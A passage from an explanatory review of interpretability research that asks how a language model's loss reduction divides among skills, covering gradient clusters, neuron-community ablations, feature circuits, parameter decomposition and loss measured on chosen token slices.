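Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They computed a profile of 32 numbers for each of 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They did not select tokens for low loss, so the sample includes difficult tokens that QDG would have excluded.

The clustering method links each token to the 45 with the most similar profiles and searches for groups with few links to the outside. Conductance, the measure of separation, is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of it. It is close to 1 for a random set of tokens and close to 0 for an isolated group. The algorithm starts from a random token, finds the best-separated group around it, sets that group aside and starts again. It rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens and groups that include nearly every token the search could reach,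 which occur in the dense middle of the data.

The algorithm does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance, but that number still depends on thresholds such as these. The algorithm also leaves many tokens unclustered. The 510 clusters contain 976 tokens on average, so together they cover at most 64% of the sample.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a label for each cluster, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels. They also read 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters. In 11 of the clusters, at least three quarters of the examples clearly fitted the theme. The share was above 90% in seven clusters, including all the ones they had picked at random.

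The clusters reflect a token's function as well as its spelling. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Some clusters each cover one part of a sequence, such as the opening bracket, name, attributes or closing bracket of an HTML tag. Both this method and QDG found a cluster of line breaks in text with a limited line width.

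The two methods are related but not equivalent. Gordon and colleagues note that they would be formally related if the loss landscape around the trained model were nondegenerate, meaning roughly that it curves upward in every direction. But neural networks typically have many directions in which the loss hardly changes.

### Agreement with other methods and larger models

To check whether the clusters reflect the model's structure, Gordon and colleagues looked for the same patterns with a different method, sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large list. The researchers had none for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers.

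A feature counted as a match for a cluster if it was unusually active on the predicted token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the examples checked. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Almost all matched features were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

The two methods agree more often than chance would explain, but a 50.8% match rate doesn't mean that half of the clusters correspond one-to-one to features. In the list from Gordon and colleagues, one feature is the match for consecutive line breaks in legal documents, line breaks in wrapped legal text, negations such as "don't", and hyphens in dates. It can hardly represent all four patterns. Gordon and colleagues caution that a cluster without a match isn't necessarily spurious, because several features are normally active on one token, whereas a token has only one cluster.

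The evidence from larger models is also mixed. Gordon and colleagues measured how well the token clusters from Pythia-14M were separated in five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters had conductance well below 1 in every model, so the patterns are not unique to Pythia-14M. However, grouping tokens directly by the larger models' gradients produced fewer clusters.

| Parameters | Clusters | Length of each profile |
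|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

A larger model should have more skills, but it produced half as many clusters, so the number of clusters isn't a count of skills. Gordon and colleagues suggest that random disturbances probe a larger model less thoroughly, that distances between longer profiles are noisier, and that the boundaries between groups may blur when a model responds to more patterns. Most of the patterns they found in the larger models also appeared in the smallest one. The method needs 16 to 40 high-end graphics processors for up to five days per model, and nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier system.

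### Whether any clusters concern minds

Gordon and colleagues published their whole list of clusters, so readers can look for patterns that involve beliefs, goals or feelings. They sort most of the clusters into five categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "been" after "have" or "had"; "which" after a comma; "however" at the start of a sentence |
| Mathematics | exponents; the name of a variable after "Let" |
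| Code and markup | opening braces; names of HTML tags |
| Formatting | eight-space indents; paragraph breaks |
| Fixed phrases | "United States"; "based on"; "Thank you" |

Some clusters have more to do with meaning, such as those for months and for nouns like "people", but none appears to concern goals or feelings. The cluster closest to belief contains the word "that" after verbs of belief, knowledge or observation, as in "she believed that". Another contains "think" in "I think". A cluster of exclamation marks and ellipses in emphatic writing is somewhat related to emotion.

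The model can predict all of these tokens without inferring a state of mind. The word "that" often follows "believed" whatever the person believes, and a model can learn to predict "think" after "I" from how often the two occur together. The tokens that might depend on a belief come later, in the clause saying what the person believes. They could be almost any words, so they have little in common that would group them into one cluster.

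The absence of such clusters is weak evidence about language models in general. Pythia-14M predicts text very poorly even compared with other Pythia models, and may be unable to infer beliefs at all. None of the 13 parts of the Pile in the sample is a collection of novels or film subtitles, and much of the text comes from mathematics problems, patents, court opinions and biomedical papers. Mind-dependent predictions could also be among the 36% or more of tokens that belong to no cluster, or inside a cluster with a grammatical label.

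Sampling the 13 parts equally would distort any estimate of loss shares based on cluster sizes. Enron emails make up a thirteenth of the sample but only 0.1% of the Pile's training weight, and several clusters consist of fragments of Enron email addresses. A researcher could correct for this by reweighting the tokens, and could measure nats saved instead of counting tokens, but each token would still belong to at most one cluster. Gordon and colleagues suggest that larger models may need dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders), which would describe each profile as a combination of several patterns. The "drawer" in Tom's story could then count towards both grammar and belief, but the researcher would still need a rule for dividing its loss reduction between them.

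## Removing parts of a model to test whether a skill is separate

Gradient clusters and susceptibility profiles group tokens that respond similarly to small changes in a model, but this is only indirect evidence that the tokens share a mechanism. A more direct test is ablation, switching off the part of the model thought to carry out a skill and seeing which predictions change. If switching off one part makes the model much worse at predicting closing brackets but barely affects its other predictions, the model probably has a separate mechanism for them.

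### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of a model is necessary for a prediction if removing it substantially changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction survives the removal of everything else in some region of the model. Suppose either of two neurons is enough on its own for the model to predict that the next word is plural. Removing one of them doesn't change the prediction, so neither is necessary, but each is sufficient. If the model needs both neurons to make that prediction, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

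The choice of region to remove matters because a handful of neurons can't predict text without the rest of the network. The method of removal also matters. Researchers usually set a part's activity either to zero or to its average over many texts. If a neuron's activity is normally around 5, setting it to zero may give later layers an input that was rare in training, which may cause some of the damage.

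### Searching for neurons that work together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, applied these tests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Without choosing any skills in advance, they searched 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, for groups of neurons that the model repeatedly used together. They call these groups neuron communities.

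For each prompt, they scored the neurons in the feed-forward layers by

score = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activity at the last token of the prompt, and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activity fell to zero. A neuron with an activity of 2 and a slope of 0.3 would score 0.6. Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. As a check, they scored the neurons in one layer on four kinds of arithmetic question. The 40 highest-scoring neurons included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to addition.

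Shilov and colleagues then built a graph linking neurons that often made the list for the same prompts. Some neurons make the list so often that they coincide with many others by chance, so two neurons were linked only if they coincided on at least eight standard deviations more prompts than expected by chance. For example, two neurons that each make the list on 1% of the 10 million prompts would coincide on about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 30, so they would need to coincide on about 1,250 to be linked.

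A clustering algorithm then split the graph into groups at six levels of granularity, and the researchers kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on the list for more than a fifth of prompts.

Finally, they ran three tests on about 10 million new prompts. Each test measures how much an ablation changes the model's predictions, using the KL divergence (the extra loss the ablated model would have if the original predictions were the true probabilities).

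- **Community necessity:** setting the community's neurons to zero must change the predictions by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers to zero, except the always-on ones, must change the predictions by no more than 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting the community to zero along with those other neurons must change the predictions by at least 0.7.

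Without the third test, any group of neurons in a layer that hardly affected the prediction would seem sufficient. A community can pass the tests in only some of its layers.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The word after "an" should start with a vowel sound. One community promotes such words with six neurons, each in a different layer. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with 75% probability. Removing the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial", with 33% probability.

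Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". The six layers contain 86,016 feed-forward neurons, four of which are always on.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability of the original top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
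| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. The community is also specific to its task. It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts from the wider collection, and 99.7% of these ended in "an".

Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. The other neurons apparently make the predictions worse when the six are missing. The damage from removing a part can therefore exceed the benefit that the part and its neighbours provide together.

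### What the coverage figures mean

For 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. For 8.7%, a single community passed in at least four layers together, and for 3.3%, in at least twelve. For 6.7%, communities of at most 16 neurons were enough to explain at least one layer.

Here, a prompt counts as "explained" if a community, together with the always-on neurons, can replace the other feed-forward neurons in the tested layers. The attention layers and untested feed-forward layers still work normally, so even if a prompt is explained in one layer, most of the computation behind the prediction may still be unexplained.

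Some communities also pass the test by chance. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The real communities clearly capture something beyond chance, but the shuffled ones still reached nearly a third of their coverage.

At one level of granularity, 5,281 communities each explained at least ten prompts. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra sorted these communities into classes. The last column gives each class's share of the prompts that these communities explained.

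| Class | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or promoting particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Completing partial words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Recalling, copying and calculating | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

A few grammar communities thus help on many prompts, while many phrase communities each help on only a few. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. None of the classes covers beliefs, goals or feelings, so the table can't show whether any community helps the model infer them.

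The remaining 89.7% of prompts may not need large numbers of neurons. The search covers only the last token of each prompt, so it misses mechanisms that work across several positions. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each level of granularity, although a neuron may serve several skills. Frequent skills are also easier to find than rare ones.

The 10.3% figure is also not a share of the loss, because it counts every explained prompt equally, whether the ablation changed the predictions by 0.7 or by 7, and it leaves out prompts where the change is too small to pass the tests.

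### From gradient clusters to circuits

Ablation can also test whether a cluster of tokens has one mechanism behind it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran this test on clusters they had made using variants of QDG based on Pythia-70M's gradients, internal activity or both. They divided the model into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

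In symbols, each autoencoder approximates x, the list of numbers at some point in the model, as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and its f is how active that feature is on the current token. The constant b is the same for every token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most f values are zero on any one token. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x.

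For each cluster, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would raise the loss on the correct tokens. They kept the features with the largest effects and traced how these influenced one another. The result is a circuit, a small network of features that contributes to the predictions in the cluster. They produced thousands of circuits this way.

They had first tested the method on verbs that must agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". To measure how much of the model's performance a circuit preserved, they set everything outside it to average values and calculated

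faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

Fewer than 100 features and reconstruction errors preserved most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons preserved only half. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoders because a single error term can hold a lot of information. Shilov and colleagues cite newer work in which Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits as small and faithful as feature circuits on this task.

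The circuits showed that some clusters mix several mechanisms. In one cluster, where the correct token was always "to", one feature promoted "to" directly after words that can take an infinitive, as in "They were excited to", and another promoted it after an object, as in "They asked us to". A cluster of number sequences combined features that add one to many different numbers with features that recognise when one specific number repeats. Conversely, the circuits for subject-verb agreement across a phrase like "near the cars" and across a clause like "that the managers like" shared over 85% of their features, although a grammarian would treat these as different constructions.

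Marks and colleagues say that how to evaluate these automatically found clusters and circuits is an open problem. The autoencoders also lose information. Replacing the model's main internal activity at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, depending on the layer. Dividing the loss among features would leave this increase unassigned.

### How a model knows when to break a line

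Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text is the best-studied example of a skill first identified as a gradient cluster. Michaud and colleagues found the cluster in Pythia-70M, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, later traced the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic.

A model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so to predict a line break it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. In one of the paper's prompts, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line has reached 42 characters with "also called". If the sentence is about the element with atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. If it is about element 13, the next word is "aluminum", which is too long, so the model predicts a line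 break.

Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sparse autoencoder-style features represent the character count of a line, rather than a single unit that switches on when the line is full. Each feature is active over its own range, and the ranges overlap, so one is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Together they approximate a continuous curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay close to a twisting curve in only six dimensions. They argue that a straight line would put neighbouring counts too close together, while a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful.

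Several attention heads build this curve together. Others compare it with a similar curve for the line width, each rotating one curve so that it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remain in the line. That number differs between heads, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of how much space is left. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word.

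Ablation confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the dimensions that contain it had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. Moving the model's internal activity to another point on the curve changed whether it predicted a break in the "aluminum" prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by inserting "@@", which diverted the relevant attention heads. This string marks positions in some records of code changes.

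Counting is therefore a fairly separate skill, but predicting the line break is not, because it depends on both how much room is left and which element has atomic number 13. Any division of the loss on that token would have to assign part of it to chemistry. Counting also has no obvious number of units. It could be treated as one skill, ten features or 150 separate values.

A model can still learn a continuous representation suddenly. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small model trained on line breaks in artificial text. The counting curve formed abruptly, and the model began to predict the breaks accurately during that change. Early in training, removing the dimensions for the character count had no effect.

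T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that open models have counting features similar to Claude's, and that automatically generated labels often don't describe what these features do in counting. Adding up the loss by skill from such labels could therefore give wrong totals.

### Why there may be no single list of features

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder has, and a larger number often changes what the features are. An autoencoder with few features might have one for line breaks, while one with more has separate features for line breaks in poems, emails and legal documents. Researchers call this feature splitting. Gurnee and colleagues found some of it in Claude. The character-count features were much the same in autoencoders of different sizes, but some features split according to the line width.

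In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every passage in the training data. It would reconstruct each passage with a single feature but reveal nothing about which mechanisms the passages share. If we counted each feature as a quantum, the number of quanta and how often each is used would depend on the size of the dictionary.

Neuron communities raise a similar problem. The best level of granularity alone covered 5.7% of prompts, and all six levels together covered 10.3%, so no single way of splitting the graph captured all the useful groups.

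### Dividing the weights instead of the activity

Parameter decomposition is a way to find mechanisms directly in a model's weights. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it as a search for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for each example. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it more practical and recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

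In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. This method allows a single prediction to depend on many mechanisms, unlike a clustering method that puts each token in one group.

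The method trains a second network to estimate which subcomponents each token needs. The others must be removable in any combination, partly or completely, without changing the output. This is stricter than only requiring that the output stay the same when they are all removed at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "cat" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so the method counts both as important. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

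The same rule discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies. If the method did this and marked only one copy as important, the others would distort the output whenever they were left on. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main experiment, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (with a different threshold for "in use"). In two kinds of transcoder, which imitate the model's feed-forward layers using sparse features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

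This is encouraging evidence for a stable list of parts, but the decomposition is still imperfect:

| Version of the model | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents marked as needed | 2.94 |

The difference between a loss of 2.94 and 2.71 is substantial, since the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Removing some combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts also changes the model's predictions considerably. An adversarial search for such combinations changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps and 25 with 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

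The parts don't correspond neatly to skills either. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. Others are so general that it would be odd to call them skills. One pair, which directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, was important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing it would probably damage grammar, copying and factual recall together, so the rise in loss would not be specific to any one of them.

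### Redundancy

Shilov and colleagues examined redundancy in the "an" community by testing all 64 combinations of its six neurons on 100 prompts. They kept the other feed-forward neurons in those layers at zero, except the always-on ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Community neurons removed | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
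| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All except the strongest neuron | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons together raises the divergence by 4.5, but the increases from removing them one at a time add up to less than 0.1. Testing only single neurons would therefore make the community seem to do almost nothing. The other neurons can make up for the loss of even the strongest one, which can do most of the job alone. By contrast, in a community that copies names from the context, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

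Whole skills can be redundant too. Removing the "an" community hardly changed the model's predictions when the prompt ended in a phrase like "to give you an", because "example" is the likely next word anyway. An ablation would attribute almost none of the loss reduction on this token to the vowel rule, although the rule alone would exclude most other words. Removal can therefore understate a skill's share of the loss reduction, especially where several kinds of evidence predict the same word.

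Averaging a part's effect over every order of removal, as in the two-skill example at the start, would divide the credit among redundant parts. For six neurons, this takes 64 measurements, all of which Shilov and colleagues made. For the 205 subcomponents behind an average token in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, it would take 2^205 measurements, or about 5 × 10^61, so researchers would have to estimate the average from a sample. They would still have to decide which subcomponents belong to which skill.

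## Sorting loss by types of token chosen in advance

Researchers can start with a skill and write a rule that picks out the tokens likely to need it, instead of searching a model for its skills. A set of tokens chosen this way is a slice. The tokens in a slice may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the skill, so the loss on a slice means little by itself. Most studies therefore compare two models on the same slice.

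### A slice's share of the gap

If the gap is the weaker model's mean loss minus the stronger model's, then

slice's share of the gap = (slice's fraction of tokens × gap on the slice) / overall gap

Suppose a slice contains 6% of tokens, and the gap in average loss between a weaker and a stronger model is 0.7 nats on the slice and 0.05 nats overall. The slice contributes 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.042 nats, or 84% of the overall gap. The other 94% of tokens have an average gap of less than 0.01 nats.

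A random 6% of tokens would account for about 6% of the gap. The slice accounts for 84%, so the gap is heavily concentrated there, though this doesn't establish why.

### Recalling rare word pairs

The best-known use of this formula is in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which examined why transformers predicted text better than gated convolutions, a design that requires less computation. Attention compares the current position with every earlier one, so it can find a name wherever it last occurred. A convolution combines earlier positions using weights that depend on distance and stay the same for every text. Gating multiplies the result by a transformed copy of the input.

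The researchers suspected a weakness in associative recall, the use of a cue to retrieve something seen earlier. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later says "Tim", a model can predict "Rice" by recalling the earlier pair. Nobody knows exactly which tokens in ordinary text require this, so the researchers counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the context and appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. The frequency limit excludes pairs like "of the", which a model could have memorised. This rule selected 6.4% of tokens in the Pile.

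On average, these tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between the gated convolutions and attention. The table compares a 360-million-parameter attention model with four other models of about the same size. The gaps and the last column are calculated from the published perplexities (perplexity is e raised to the mean loss in nats).

| Model | Overall gap (nats) | Gap on recall tokens | Gap on other tokens | Published share | Share from the formula |
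|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution without gating | 0.330 | 1.90 | 0.211 | 41% | 37% |
| H3 | 0.095 | 0.89 | 0.035 | 66% | 60% |
| Hyena | 0.065 | 0.66 | 0.012 | 98% | 65% |
| RWKV | 0.036 | 0.66 | −0.010 | 100% | 116% |

The 82% is therefore only approximate. For Hyena, the formula gives a much lower share than the published one, and the difference is too large to come from rounding the perplexities. RWKV did slightly better than attention on the other tokens, so recall tokens account for more than 100% of its overall gap with attention. Still, in every row the gap is many times larger on recall tokens than on other tokens. Arora and colleagues also found that an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

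### Why recall was tractable

The rule uses only the text and a table of pair counts, so the researchers could apply it to more than 10 million tokens without judging any of them individually. They also had pairs of models with the same training data and a similar overall design but different methods of moving information between positions. They had a theoretical reason to expect one method to be worse at recall.

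This also allowed an experiment in which Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolutional model, but let them act only at positions where the current token had occurred before. These layers closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens, while attention at randomly chosen positions closed none of it.

The added layers also reduced the loss on the other tokens, from 2.44 to 2.35 nats, about the same as the attention model's 2.36. This may be because the rule misses many tokens that benefit from recall. It leaves out common pairs, even when the model looks them up in the context, and counts only exact repeats. The researchers note that language models often need to recall looser matches, such as synonyms.

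### The same rule applied to linear attention

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, applied nearly the same rule to a newer family of models. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. They trained four versions of linear attention and a standard attention model, each with about 340 million parameters, on educational web pages. The shares below are rough because they come from losses rounded to a hundredth of a nat.

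| Linear attention model | Gap on recall tokens (nats) | Gap on other tokens | Recall tokens' share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7% |
| Gated Linear Attention | 0.22 | 0.02 | 16% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.14 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.12 | −0.02 | None (better than attention overall) |

All four models are worse at recall, but recall tokens account for at most about a fifth of the overall gap, far below the 82% in the earlier study. This is partly because the gap on these tokens is smaller and partly because only 1.7% of tokens met the rule. With the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rule selected 3.8% of tokens in a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and 4.3% with GPT-2's tokenizer. The share of tokens selected therefore depends on the text and the vocabulary as well as on the skill.

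Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested what kind of recall the rule measures. They looked at the second mention of rare words, at least 512 tokens after the first. When the same token came before the word both times, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the attention model's. When a different token came before it, the difference was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. The linear models' weakness is therefore mainly in recall from an exact cue rather than in remembering earlier text generally.

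The gap depends partly on how the models are trained. When the researchers repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that benefited from distant context, all four linear models matched the ordinarily trained attention model on long-distance recall tokens, though their general predictions became slightly worse.

### From the gap to the loss reduction

A slice of tokens may account for most of the gap between two models but little of the reduction in loss from a simple baseline. In *Zoology*, the attention model with 360 million parameters had a loss of 0.69 nats on recall tokens and 2.36 on the others. Suppose a word-frequency baseline had losses of 10 and 7 nats on the same two groups. The model would have reduced the loss by 9.31 nats on each recall token and 4.64 on each of the others. Since recall tokens are 6.4% of the total, they would account for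 about 12% of the loss reduction.

Even 12% would probably overstate the contribution of recall, because it counts the whole reduction in loss on those tokens as recall, although grammar and the topic of the text would also have ruled out most wrong words. Measuring the gap in loss between two models avoids some of this problem because both have learned the grammar, but the result then describes only the difference between those two models.

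### Early and late positions in the context

Researchers can also sort tokens by their position in the text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there in models of many sizes.

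Attention heads that copy repeated sequences, called induction heads, appeared during the same period. They work with an earlier head that records the preceding token at each position. When the current token is "Mrs", an induction head attends to the token after an earlier "Mrs" and raises that token's probability. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" during this period, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley".

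In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions. One-layer models, which cannot combine heads from different layers to form induction heads, showed little in-context learning until the researchers changed their design to make induction possible. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. Olsson and colleagues nevertheless suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, including forms more abstract than copying.

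*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) later challenged this broader claim with an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Training ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair already seen in the context, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. This slice is much larger than the one in *Zoology*, mainly because it includes common pairs. A looser rule that also counted pairs of similar tokens excluded 52.5%.

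The model became much worse at repeating random sequences, but it could still infer a task from examples, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for an ordinary model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

The difference in loss between early and late positions therefore reflects several skills. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for tokens that could not be copied from an earlier pair, the sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared. They concluded that the usual measure mostly reflects copying.

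Even copying involves more than one mechanism. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy whole words or their meanings, alongside the heads that copy individual tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A rule that counts only exact repeats as recall would miss these paraphrases, even though they draw on the same earlier passage.

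### Short word sequences and distant context

Another way to sort tokens is by how much context the model needs to predict them. For each token, Wang and colleagues, whose S-shaped curves gave each token a learning time, found the shortest context that gave the model 90% of its full performance. Models first learned the tokens they could predict from a short sequence of words. The average learning time rose steadily with the required context, up to tokens that needed more than 256 preceding tokens. This shows the order in which the loss fell, but not how much of the reduction came from each group of tokens.

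Studies of longer contexts give different impressions of how many tokens benefit. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that distant text helped only a subset, such as rare words and tokens that could be copied only from far back. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and that more tokens improved than got worse. But the 40% figure includes improvements of any size, and nearly half of the tokens would improve even if longer contexts caused only small random changes.

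The LongPPL measure uses a stricter rule proposed by Fang and colleagues. A reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full context and once with only nearby text. The rule keeps a token if the full context clearly improves the prediction and the token is then reasonably easy to predict. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses LongPPL to compare models, but skips texts with fewer than 10 kept tokens because they often gave unstable results.

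The second condition excludes some tokens that depend on distant text. A quarrel in chapter one might make a certain insult 20 times more likely in chapter ten, but still improbable. The rule would exclude the insult because its loss remains high. It would also exclude tokens that depend on distant clues the reference model cannot use, so the slice depends on that model's abilities as well as on the text.

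### Function words, content words and brackets

Word classes are easier to label. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) used an automatic tagger to sort words by part of speech, then compared two models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and the hybrid model Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and by 0.024 nats on function words, such as "the" and "of". The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how difficult, common and repetitive the tokens were.

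One explanation is that there are many more content words to choose from. Li and Merrill proved that once a predictor knows that the next word belongs to a class of n words, further information can reduce its expected loss by at most log n. The limit is 2.1 nats for a class of eight words and 9.9 nats for a class of 20,000 nouns, so there is far more room for one model to do better than another on the nouns.

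The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared on long repeated sequences, and it was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. A closing bracket completes something already in the context, which attention can find directly.

Sorting tokens can also reveal differences that cancel out in the average loss. In a comparison of models with 1 billion parameters, a transformer and a purely recurrent network had about the same overall loss late in training. The recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five, but lower on content words that did not complete a repeated sequence. The slice-share formula would not work here because it would divide by an overall gap close to zero.

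However, word classes don't identify the skill behind a prediction. Predicting a noun may require copying it from the previous sentence or following everything that has happened in a story. Li and Merrill describe their tags as noisy proxies. The groups can also overlap. In Python code, a token may contain both a closing bracket and a colon, and Li and Merrill count its loss under both labels.

Overlap is a bigger problem when researchers combine different kinds of slice. The second "Dursley" in a novel is a content word, a repeated name and part of a work of fiction. If separate studies found that content words, recall tokens and fiction accounted for 60%, 50% and 30% of a gap, the total would be 140%. Researchers could avoid double counting by grouping tokens by combination, such as repeated content words in fiction. The shares would then add up to 100%, but the loss on "Dursley" would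 still depend on more than one skill.

### Text domains

In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured loss on 546 kinds of text, including Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages, rather than labelling individual tokens. Most of the labels for the texts came from existing information such as web addresses, so they didn't have to judge what each passage required of a model.

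The labels partly reflect how people collected and cleaned the text. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of academic papers from another, which correspond to losses of about 12.9 and 2.6 nats per token. The first collection contained a lot of LaTeX, the code that scientists use to format papers. The model had trained only on filtered web pages, so its high loss on that collection is weak evidence about its knowledge of science.

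Document length can also distort the comparison. Short posts from the social network Gab had high loss, while long discussions from the message board 4chan had lower loss because they gave the model more context. Magnusson and colleagues warn that such differences may have little to do with how well a model fits the subject matter.

When loss in one Pythia model was sorted by the predicted token, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total. Common tokens had lower loss on average but occurred so often that they dominated the total. A small change in how well a model predicts commas and common words could therefore affect the mean loss more than a large improvement on a rare skill.

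### Labels from language models

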